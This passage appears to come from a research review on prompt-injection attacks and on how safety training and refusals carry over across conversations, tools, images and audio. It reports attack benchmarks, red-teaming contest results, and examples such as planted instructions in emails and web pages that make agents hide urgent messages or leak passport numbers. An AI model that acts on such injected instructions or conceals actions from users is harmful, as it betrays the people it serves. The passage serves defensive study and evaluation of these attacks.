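- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Ordinary code calculates the scores by checking what changed in the simulated accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

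An agent that refused every request would score 0% on all three. Stopping work at the first suspicious sentence isn't a good solution either, because anyone who can email the user could then stop the assistant from working.

Attack success can also be low because a model is incompetent. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

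AgentDojo's tasks are too simple because an agent can plan nearly all of them from the user's request alone, and the tool outputs rarely contain instructions that it needs to follow. Real web pages often contain such instructions, such as a checkout notice telling the customer to log in first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AgentDyn*, which has 60 longer tasks and 560 security cases. Every task includes a helpful instruction from a third party and requires the agent to change its plan along the way.

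The table shows their results for GPT-4o with different defences.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Separate model detects injections | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Separate model detects injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
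| Tool Filter | Picks the allowed tools before reading anything | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks any changes to it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI's detector stopped almost every attack, but only by stopping almost every task, because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 didn't disrupt tasks when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool output, including the information the user needed.

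The attack rates in the table probably understate the danger. All the attacks used one widely known template, and Li and colleagues chose older models for their main comparison because newer ones had probably been trained on it. But they told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that some products have.

### Public competitions

A fixed set of attacks can't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run public contests in which people compete for prizes by attacking anonymised models. The UK AI Security Institute and several large AI developers supported both contests described below.

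| | Spring 2025 contest | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Kinds of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the earlier contest, reports that 27.1% of indirect injections succeeded, compared with 5.7% of attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action (36.8% compared with 4.2%). We would expect this if the argument from authorship is right. But participants could choose their own scenarios and methods, so the two groups of attacks differed in more than their route. The contest is therefore weaker evidence about carry-over than an experiment that sends the same instruction by both routes.

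In the later contest, an attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent emails. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

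These lower rates don't show that models had become safer since the first contest. The later contest also required concealment and counted every attempt, including the roughly 200,000 that participants never submitted for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Participants could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their measured rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Even a rate of 0.5% could matter for an agent that reads thousands of emails and web pages.

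Neither contest showed that larger or more capable models were reliably harder to attack. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different attack success rates. In the later contest, models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but with only 13 models, the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3).

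Among models from the same company, the more capable ones were sometimes more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. This pattern did not hold across companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its general ability does.

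Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected on a weak one could therefore get a perfect score even though other attacks would succeed.

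Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new models, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest aimed at the agent software that companies use in their products.

### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source, with the company's system message at the top, then the user, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added a rank just above the user for developers who build products on its models. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

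Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI state the rule precisely in *IH-Challenge*. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role *i*, counting down from the top. The model narrows its options one role at a time:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the developer requires answers in French and a web page demands English, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the page.

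Taken literally, the rule would let the planted comment through, because the comment doesn't conflict with the user's request. An assistant can list the ingredients of a soup and also add a tuba to the calendar. Blocking the comment requires a further rule from a higher role, such as an instruction never to act on requests found in tool outputs. The login notices in AgentDyn show that this further rule would need exceptions.

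Google DeepMind took a more direct approach with Gemini 2.5 and trained it on simulated attacks. Each training example contained:

- a list of the tools that the model could use
- an earlier conversation that included private information, such as a passport number
- a harmless request from the user, such as to summarise an email
- a tool output with a planted instruction to send the private information to the attacker
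- a response that completed the user's task and ignored the planted instruction

Single-turn text corpora lack the tools, the tool output and this kind of response.

Shi and colleagues tested the core models without the extra protections in Google's products. They used automated attacks to try to extract passport numbers through an email tool, which the training had included, and a calendar tool, which it had not. The table gives the success rate of the best attack text from each method.

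| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. The protection carried over to the calendar tool fairly well against two of the methods but hardly at all against TAP. Beam Search, which adds random-looking text to its attacks, lost nearly all its effect, while the two methods that write in ordinary language kept much of theirs. Gemini 2.5 was also newer and more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability also made it better at following the attackers' instructions, which would hide some of the training's benefit.

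Testing only with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more resistant. A set of attacks written for Gemini 2.0 worked on that model 92% of the time but on Gemini 2.5 only 18% of the time, even though the training did not include the tools used in this test.

A written warning reduced attack success more than the training did in the one case where the researchers compared them. After the tool output, they added a reminder not to reveal private information. With this reminder, TAP attacks through the calendar succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But a blanket warning could also stop an assistant from sharing a user's details when the user wants it to, for example with an airline.

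OpenAI's 2026 work used much simpler tasks. Each task in IH-Challenge has a high-ranking instruction, such as to include a certain word or keep a PIN secret, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. During training, an attacker model fills the slot with a message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction, and keeps revising the message against the current version of that model. A short program then checks whether the response followed the instruction.

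This training also needed examples where the right answer was to comply. Some tasks contained a harmless request that looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer had said wasn't confidential, and the model failed if it refused. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95% to 83%.

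With all the tasks included, training raised the share of attacks that GPT-5 mini resisted in OpenAI's internal prompt injection test from 44% to 100%. On a public test that includes injections, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. The training tasks looked nothing like an agent's everyday work, so the internal result suggests that learning which role outranks another can carry over to new situations. However, the attacks in the internal test were fixed in advance.

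Human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts against the latter. Those assignments used the same types of task as the training, so they are weaker evidence about injections in tool outputs. The training also slightly lowered the win rate of the model's ordinary chat replies against those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

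The training also helped with harmful requests from users. When Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system message, the trained model gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. With the policy in place, a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and the model had learned to resolve such conflicts.

Other researchers have put the ranking into the model's input as well as its training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies and marks every token with its rank. It uses more ranks than the three or four in earlier work. Meta's SecAlign model also learned from pairs of replies, where the better reply follows the user and the worse one follows the injected text. Attacks on it succeeded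 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, where it completed 55% of tasks when there was no attack. That was a better balance between resisting attacks and completing tasks than any add-on defence achieved with GPT-4o.

### Limiting what an injection can cause

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDojo* that attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences, including some that stopped nearly every fixed attack. Some researchers therefore assume that injected instructions will sometimes fool the model, and design the surrounding system to limit the damage.

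The simplest version is Tool Filter, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. An assistant that has only a tool for reading web pages can't change a calendar, whatever instructions a page contains. In AgentDojo's original tests, this cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter can't help when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, as in 17% of the cases.

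CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and other researchers (2025), goes further by dividing the work between two models, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A planning model receives the user's request but never any outside content. It writes a complete program for the task, and ordinary software runs that program step by step. When a step requires reading a web page or an email, a second model reads it and returns a value, such as a date or a list, but can't add steps to the program.

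For the soup recipe, the program would fetch the page, extract the ingredients and show them to the user. It would contain no step that accesses the calendar, so a comment on the page could not cause any calendar action. The software guarantees this even if the model reading the page has no resistance to hidden instructions, so it matters much less whether safety training carries over to tool outputs.

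The guarantee covers which actions the system takes, but not the information it uses in them. A planted comment could still make the reading model report the wrong ingredients, or the wrong address in a task that involves sending an email. CaMeL tries to limit this with rules about where data may go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes these rules as checks on each tool call that take account of where the data came from. Someone has to write rules that allow every legitimate use.

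CaMeL loses the most usefulness on tasks with steps that the planner can't foresee. On AgentDojo, it stopped nearly all attacks and still completed many of the tasks, according to Li and colleagues. On AgentDyn, it completed no tasks with any of the four models they tested. If a shop asks for a code that it has just emailed to the customer, a program written in advance has no step for fetching it. All of AgentDyn's tasks include unforeseen steps like this, so CaMeL would do better on an ordinary mix of work. DRIFT completed more of the AgentDyn tasks because it lets the plan change after a check.

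Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are an especially hard case because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs in advance to handle many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, this approach kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

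It also let attackers make the system take the wrong branch of its own plan. For example, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it, because the plan already included a step for closing such notices. Rules about data do little to prevent this, since a click at a given point on the screen could have any effect.

### Pages with no planted instructions

Retrieved text can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody has tampered with the text. In this case, the harmful request comes from the user, so the model should refuse it.

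In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models and GPT-4o mini on harmful requests, first without retrieval and then as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. They also tried a safety prompt that told the agent to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows the average refusal rate across the five models for two sets of harmful requests. It includes only one of the study's two web agents.

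| Setting | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 63% |
| Web | 78% | 61% |
| Wikipedia with safety prompt | 85% | 72% |
| Web with safety prompt | 86% | 70% |

Access to Wikipedia lowered refusals almost as much as access to the whole web, so harmful web pages can't be the main cause. In most of these comparisons, the safety prompt reversed less than half of the drop in refusals. The experiment doesn't prove that the retrieved text caused the drop, because the agents also had tools and extra instructions. Rodríguez and colleagues found that making tools visible can lower refusals by itself.

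Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated these influences in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, and rated whether each page discouraged the harmful behaviour or helped with it. Eight open models answered the requests with no page, with a page pasted into the prompt, or with the same page fetched by a tool. A judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

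Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. The harmful details came from the model's knowledge, not from the page. The effect was strongest when the page was closely related to the request, which is also when retrieval is most useful.

How the page reached the model made a smaller difference. The average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page while answering the harmful request, and 2.47 when the researchers pasted it in. It was 2.44 when the model fetched the page in response to a harmless message and then received the harmful request. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a tool call, although fetching the page and answering in one step seems to make the model somewhat more likely to comply.

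Some of the increase may come from the wording of the prompts. Only the versions with a page included an instruction to base the answer on the content, and that instruction may compete with the training to refuse. But wording alone wouldn't explain why related pages had a stronger effect than unrelated ones. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, though Nawal and colleagues saw similar patterns in several leading closed models.

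Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines cases in which harmful documents among the search results cause such refusals.

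## Training on one surface and testing on another

Tests of finished models usually can't show whether safe behaviour carried over to a surface or came from training on it, because most safety training data is private. Training experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the training data, leave a surface out of it, and measure how much safer the model becomes on that surface. They can also test the same model before training to see how safe it already was.

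The fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaking and the training against prompt injection both used examples of the attack they were meant to stop. For conversations, tool calls, images and audio, researchers have also tried training without such examples. These experiments all used open models, mostly small ones.

### From single turns to conversations

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images and text. They compared six published methods that use single-turn data with their own method, SaFeR-Steer, which uses conversations. The table gives the share of cases that passed a safety test, for the three single-turn methods that did best on single questions.

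| Training | 3B, single turn | 3B, conversation | 7B, single turn | 7B, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3% | 12.6% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| TIS | 73.2% | 26.9% | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL | 73.5% | 23.8% | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0% | 32.4% | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| SaFeR-Steer | 81.8% | 55.6% | 87.9% | 64.9% |

Much of the fall from about 73% to between 24% and 27% for TIS and SPA-VL has nothing to do with the added training, because the original 3B model also fell, from 48.3% to 12.6%. Hu and colleagues nonetheless describe the fall as a collapse of safety training.

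The two tests also had different pass marks. A judge model scored each reply from −3 to 3. A single reply needed a 3 to pass, while a conversation needed an average of at least 2.8, so one score of 1 is enough to fail a six-turn conversation. If every reply had an independent 73% chance of scoring 3, all six replies would score 3 in only about 15% of six-turn conversations. A model could therefore be as safe at each turn of a conversation as it is in a single reply and still do far worse on the conversation test.

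The gain over the original model is a better measure of carry-over. On the 3B model, TIS added 25 percentage points on single turns and 14 in conversations, and SPA-VL added 25 and 11, so roughly half of the improvement carried over. SaFeR-VLM carried over better, adding 24 and 20 points on the 3B model. On the 7B model, it added more in conversations (31 points) than on single turns (18). The MMDPO method added 12 points on single turns to the 3B model but less than one in conversations.

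Hu and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn data on the same 3B model with the same kind of fine-tuning. Training on single-turn examples raised the conversation score from 12.6% to 21.8%, while training on conversations raised it to 41.6%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, but it favours the conversations because they average about six turns, so each has several replies to learn from, and because the team built them by much the same process as the test conversations. The full SaFeR-Steer method also helped on SafeMT, a benchmark from another group, where it raised the 3B model's safety score from 42.3% to 67.0%.

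Conversations that suit this kind of training are scarcer than single prompts. Among datasets with images, SPA-VL has 100,788 single-turn entries and BeaverTails-V has 30,000. InterSafe-V, which is multi-turn, has 11,770 dialogues of about four turns. Hu and colleagues made their dialogues from single-turn data. One model expanded each prompt into a series of user messages, a second, playing an attacker, rewrote them, and a third answered. They kept a dialogue only if every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average, which left 12,934 for fine-tuning.

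A further 2,000 dialogues served for reinforcement learning, in which a "tutor" model scored each reply and then wrote the next attack in response to it. The reward for a whole conversation was

*R* = λ × (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) × (average turn score),

with scores from 0 to 1. Suppose three replies score 1 and a fourth scores 0.2. The average is 0.8, which hides the bad reply, but with λ at 0.5 the reward drops to 0.5.

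Safety carried over well in the other direction, from multi-turn training to single-turn tests. Multi-turn training raised the 3B model's single-turn score to 81.8%, higher than any single-turn method did. However, some of the training dialogues had only one turn, and every longer one begins with a reply to a single message, so single turns were not really new to the model.

### Single-turn data with a different objective

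*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only single-turn data and changed the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Each of its 400 examples contains a harmful request, a safe reply and a rejected reply. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the probability of every token in the safe reply with equal weight. TRACE, short for trajectory return attribution and contrastive erasure, differs in three ways.

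First, it gives more weight to the tokens that lead to a refusal. The method compares the original model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. For token *j* of the safe reply, *r*ⱼ is the log-probability under the original minus the log-probability under the copy, so it is large for words that only a refusing model would write. Each token then also receives part of the credit for what follows it:

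*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + λ*G*ⱼ₊₁

Suppose the reply is "I cannot help", the *r* values of its words are 0.2, 3.0 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. Working backwards from the last word gives *G* values of 0.4 for "help", 3.2 for "cannot" and 1.8 for "I". The word "I" has the lowest *r*, but it opens the refusal and ends up with more weight than "help".

Second, TRACE suppresses only a few positions in the rejected reply, since much of the reply may be harmless wording. It picks the positions where the model being trained favours the rejected text most strongly compared with the original model. At each one, it targets both the token in the text and the likeliest alternatives, because a model trained not to use one harmful word can often use another. Third, TRACE penalises large gradients, which move the model further at each training step, to discourage changes that might damage other abilities.

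Li and colleagues tested the trained models with seven multi-turn attacks. Five adapt to the model's replies and two replay fixed messages, including those from the Scale AI study of human attackers. An attack counted as successful if a judge found any reply in the conversation harmful. The table gives the average success rate over the seven attacks for the three smaller models. "Best rival" is the most effective of seven other training methods, all using the same 400 examples.

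| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 58.7% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.4% | 53.7% | 49.9% | 27.3% |

Across these and two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, attacks succeeded an average of 29.0% of the time with TRACE, compared with 51.9% for the best rival on each model. TRACE had the lowest success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. On Qwen3.6 27B, conversational attacks originally succeeded 47% of the time. TRACE lowered that rate to 34%, while the seven other methods all raised it, to between 55% and 59%.

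Ordinary fine-tuning on single-turn pairs barely improved safety in conversations. Poor carry-over doesn't fully explain this, because the same training also did little against one of the two single-turn attacks. The success rate of GCG, which appends machine-optimised text to a request, went from 18.0% to 17.3% on Gemma and rose from 18.6% to 25.9% on Llama. With TRACE, it fell to 0.1% on Gemma and 3.3% on Llama. Much of TRACE's advantage may therefore come from strengthening refusals in general, not specifically in conversations.

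X-Teaming still succeeded 54% of the time on average against TRACE models, and 77% of the time on Qwen3.5 9B.

Li and colleagues also derive a condition for carry-over. They first prove that a low training loss on single prompts guarantees nothing about conversations, since two models can have the same loss and behave quite differently later in a dialogue. A guarantee requires some link between the two settings. Their bound on the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation is

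risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − *e*^(2ε − Δ))] × *B* + *L*.

- *B* is a risk budget, which adds up the original model's probability of unsafe tokens over the conversations that the trained model has.
- ρ is the share of that budget in situations where the harmful intent matches a training example.
- Δ measures how far training suppressed unsafe tokens on the matching examples, by a factor of at least *e*^Δ.
- ε measures how much the probability of unsafe tokens can differ between a training prompt and a conversation with the same intent.
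- *L* is any increase in risk in situations that the training did not cover.

Suppose training makes unsafe tokens 100 times less likely, moving to a conversation can change their probability by a factor of three, and 80% of the budget is covered. The two changes of setting can together weaken this reduction by a factor of nine, so the covered risk falls to at most 9% of its former level, and the total to at most 27% of *B*, plus *L*. If *e*^Δ were less than nine, the bound would not guarantee any improvement. The theorem explains why stronger suppression on single prompts could help in conversations, but it doesn't predict the success rates in the table, which depend on the values of ρ, ε and *L* for a real model and attacker.

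### Written refusals and tool calls

Nawal and colleagues ran a small test on seven open models to see whether refusals in prose carry over to tool calls. It was part of their study in which models often wrote a refusal alongside a harmful call to fetch a web page. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of these examples included a tool. They then tested the models on 296 different harmful requests, each with a tool for fetching a page.

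After training, three models made far fewer harmful calls and still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of harmless requests. The share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral Nemo, from 90% to about 28%, and by 54.8 points for Hermes 3, from 85% to about 30%. Llama 3.1 8B improved least, by 19.6 points, and still made the call for about half of the harmful requests.

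The other four models give no clear evidence of carry-over. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but fetched the page for only 81% of harmless requests. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 7B produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens. A test that counted only harmful calls could have recorded some of these breakdowns as successes.

The gains from fine-tuning rank the models in the same order as the effects Nawal and colleagues got by strengthening each model's text-based refusal direction. Strengthening it reduced harmful tool calls most in Mistral Nemo and least in Llama 3.1 8B, and increased them in Qwen2.5 7B, where fine-tuning failed. Fine-tuning on written refusals may therefore work best in models where refusing in prose and declining to call a tool already rely on some of the same internal mechanisms.

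This pilot had one training run per model, and the only harmless task was summarising a page. It shows that training on prose alone can reduce harmful tool calls, which can't be inferred from the rates in released models. It doesn't establish how often this works or whether the effect extends to payments and deletions.

### Text-only training and images

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with safe answers. The study fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B, an early open vision-language model, on either VLGuard or an existing text-only safety set. Both runs also used the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered. FigStep is a set of harmful instructions shown as pictures of text.

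| Training | AdvBench, typed | FigStep | Harmful images | Safe images, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.5% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 87.5% |
| Text-only safety data | 0.0% | 87.0% | 56.6% | 85.1% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Text-only training fixed the failures on typed requests but had almost no effect on pictures of text. It also didn't help when a harmful typed instruction came with a harmless image. Training on images with text worked for both, although the last two columns come from VLGuard's own test set, which resembles its training data.

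*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from text alone using unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing unwanted outputs. The training objective lowered the probability of the harmful answer, raised that of a refusal, and kept replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, this training cut the success rate of one set of image attacks from 75.7% to 7.5% and of another from 37.5% to 1.8%.

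The team concluded that unlearning with images added no benefit and could take six times as much computation. But the text set was broad, while the image set was only FigStep, whose pictures look much alike. When the team fine-tuned on a more varied set of image attacks, the attack success rates fell to 7.9% and 6.8%, so the earlier result may be due more to the image set's lack of variety than to the use of images.

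Later work suggests that both 2024 conclusions were partly right. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the text-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5 and two other early models, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. FigStep attacks then succeeded less than 5% of the time on all three. But with 90 new pictures of harmful text in a wider range of styles, between 58% and 69% of the replies contained no refusal, and a guard model judged 16% to 39% of them unsafe.

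The true rate of harmful replies is uncertain. The first measure counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, even nonsense, so the claim that most of the unlearned behaviour came back is too strong. The guard model undercounts harmful replies. Three people labelled a sample of replies from across the experiments and found that it had missed 74% of the unsafe ones from models that had been through unlearning. By either measure, success on one style of picture was a poor predictor of success on another.

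Balaji and colleagues also trained on images and tested on 72 typed prompts. The same data and method gave very different results across three models: the share of replies without a refusal fell from 95% to 3% on InstructBLIP, from 100% to 32% on IDEFICS, and only from 74% to 40% on LLaVA. The team attributes this to how each model connects pictures to text. InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 vectors, which may force pictures and text through the same later processing, while LLaVA places a longer series of picture vectors beside the words. The study had only one model per design, so other differences between the models could explain the results equally well.

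Training that updated only the vision encoder or the connector had no effect on text, so the language model itself had to change. A method called CrossInf trains only the parts of the language model that most affect the untrained format. After this training, the guard judged none of the three models' replies to the new pictures unsafe, but 47% of LLaVA's replies still contained no refusal. A developer would still have to collect a small sample from the untrained format to choose which parts to train, and the best number of parts varied by model.

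### Safety training for audio

Less is known about training on text and testing on speech. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) tested several versions of supervised safety fine-tuning on three Qwen audio models, when no dedicated safety dataset existed for such models. The gains were uneven across text, audio and mixed input, and one version made the models less safe on text alone and on audio alone.

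*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested whether harmless training on one surface damages existing refusals. It fine-tuned two models on the same harmless questions, either typed or spoken. The success rate of AdvBench requests against Audio Flamingo 3 was 7.7% before training. With a quarter of the data, it fell to 2.1% after training on text and rose to 20.2% after training on audio. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on text (16.4%) than after training on audio (9.4%).

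The paper attributes the difference to the encoders. Audio Flamingo 3 places speech far from the text representations that its refusals depend on, so audio training can erode safety in speech more easily. Qwen2.5-Omni keeps speech and text closer together, which leaves its refusals more exposed to changes from text training. This explanation is an interpretation based on two models, but the results show that the same content can have opposite effects depending on the model and whether the content is speech or text. A developer who adds harmless speech data to improve a voice assistant could therefore weaken its refusals.

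### Guard models

Classifiers generalize to new kinds of input better than most of these chat models do. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used over 210,000 labelled examples with written explanations to build guard models that check text, images, video and audio. They also trained versions on three of the four input types and tested them on the fourth. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the guard flags.

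| Input tested | F1, type included in training | F1, type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The paper reports average scores of 81.8 for types included in training and 79.4 for types left out. Simple averages of the four rows would be 77.5 and 75.8, but the gap is small either way. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, one of the two starting models, scored 56.3 on the image tests before any guard training, so most of the improvement on images didn't require image examples.

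This experiment doesn't test text-only training, because every version of the guard was trained on three types of input, and training on images may make video easier for a guard to judge. Leaving text out of training made the guard worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts, even though its training still included audio.

Safety training may carry over differently in a guard than in a chat model. A guard only has to recognise harm and output a label, while a chat model must also refuse, even though it was trained to follow instructions and continue the text. Experiments on conversations, images and tools have repeatedly found models that recognise harm and comply anyway. A guard reading a transcript does not have to give a helpful answer and has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. The tests also differ, with OmniGuard's F1 coming from fixed collections of examples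 and TRACE's multi-turn tests including attackers who revise their messages.

Guards can still fail when the format changes. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tried to avoid the problem of long conversations by compressing each one into a single message containing only the user's turns. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, either in full or compressed, and tested each on attacks in the matching format. The table gives recall, the share of attack conversations the guard flagged, for the best and worst of three compressed layouts.

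| Guard model | Full conversations | Compressed, best layout | Compressed, worst layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 30.6% |

Compressing the conversations cut the text a guard reads by about 94%. Qwen3Guard did much better on the compressed text than on full conversations with one layout, but worse with the other two. Nemotron scored 99.0%, which may not be as good as it looks, because a guard that flagged everything would score 100% and Kim doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this test.

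In a second, smaller test that did include harmless conversations, Llama Guard flagged 98% of the attacks in every compressed layout and at most 2.2% of the harmless conversations. It flagged only 17% to 25% of the attacks in the larger test, so a classifier can do badly on unfamiliar attacks even when the format stays the same. Dropping the assistant's turns also hides any harmful answer that the model has already given.

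### Over-refusal and lost ability

Safety training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests on a new surface can also lead it to refuse harmless ones. XSTest measures this with safe prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The table shows how often two models failed to answer them.

| Model | Training | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Original | 8.8% |
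| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VLGuard alone | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRACE, default setting | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRACE, weaker setting | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | W-DOOR, a rival method | 11.8% |

TRACE more than tripled over-refusal at its default setting, but caution alone doesn't explain its advantage. At the weaker setting, it refused about as many safe prompts as W-DOOR, yet multi-turn attacks succeeded 31% of the time against it and 59% against W-DOOR. For VLGuard, the ordinary examples prevented most of the damage, and 5,000 text-only examples worked as well as 5,000 with images. The worst case was in audio, where the version of fine-tuning that most improved Qwen-Audio's safety also gave it an over-refusal rate of 85.5%.

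Effects on general ability ranged from slight to severe. TRACE lowered scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense by at most 1.2 points. When TRACE was run without its gradient penalty, multi-turn attacks on Llama succeeded only 21% of the time, but the model lost a further 1.3 and 2.9 points on those tests. Image unlearning cut IDEFICS's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 24% to 12% and had almost no effect on the other two models. In conversations, TIS made Qwen2.5-VL 7B safer but lowered the share of responses rated helpful from 46% to 33%, while SaFeR-Steer raised it to 72%.

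### Data, objective or base model

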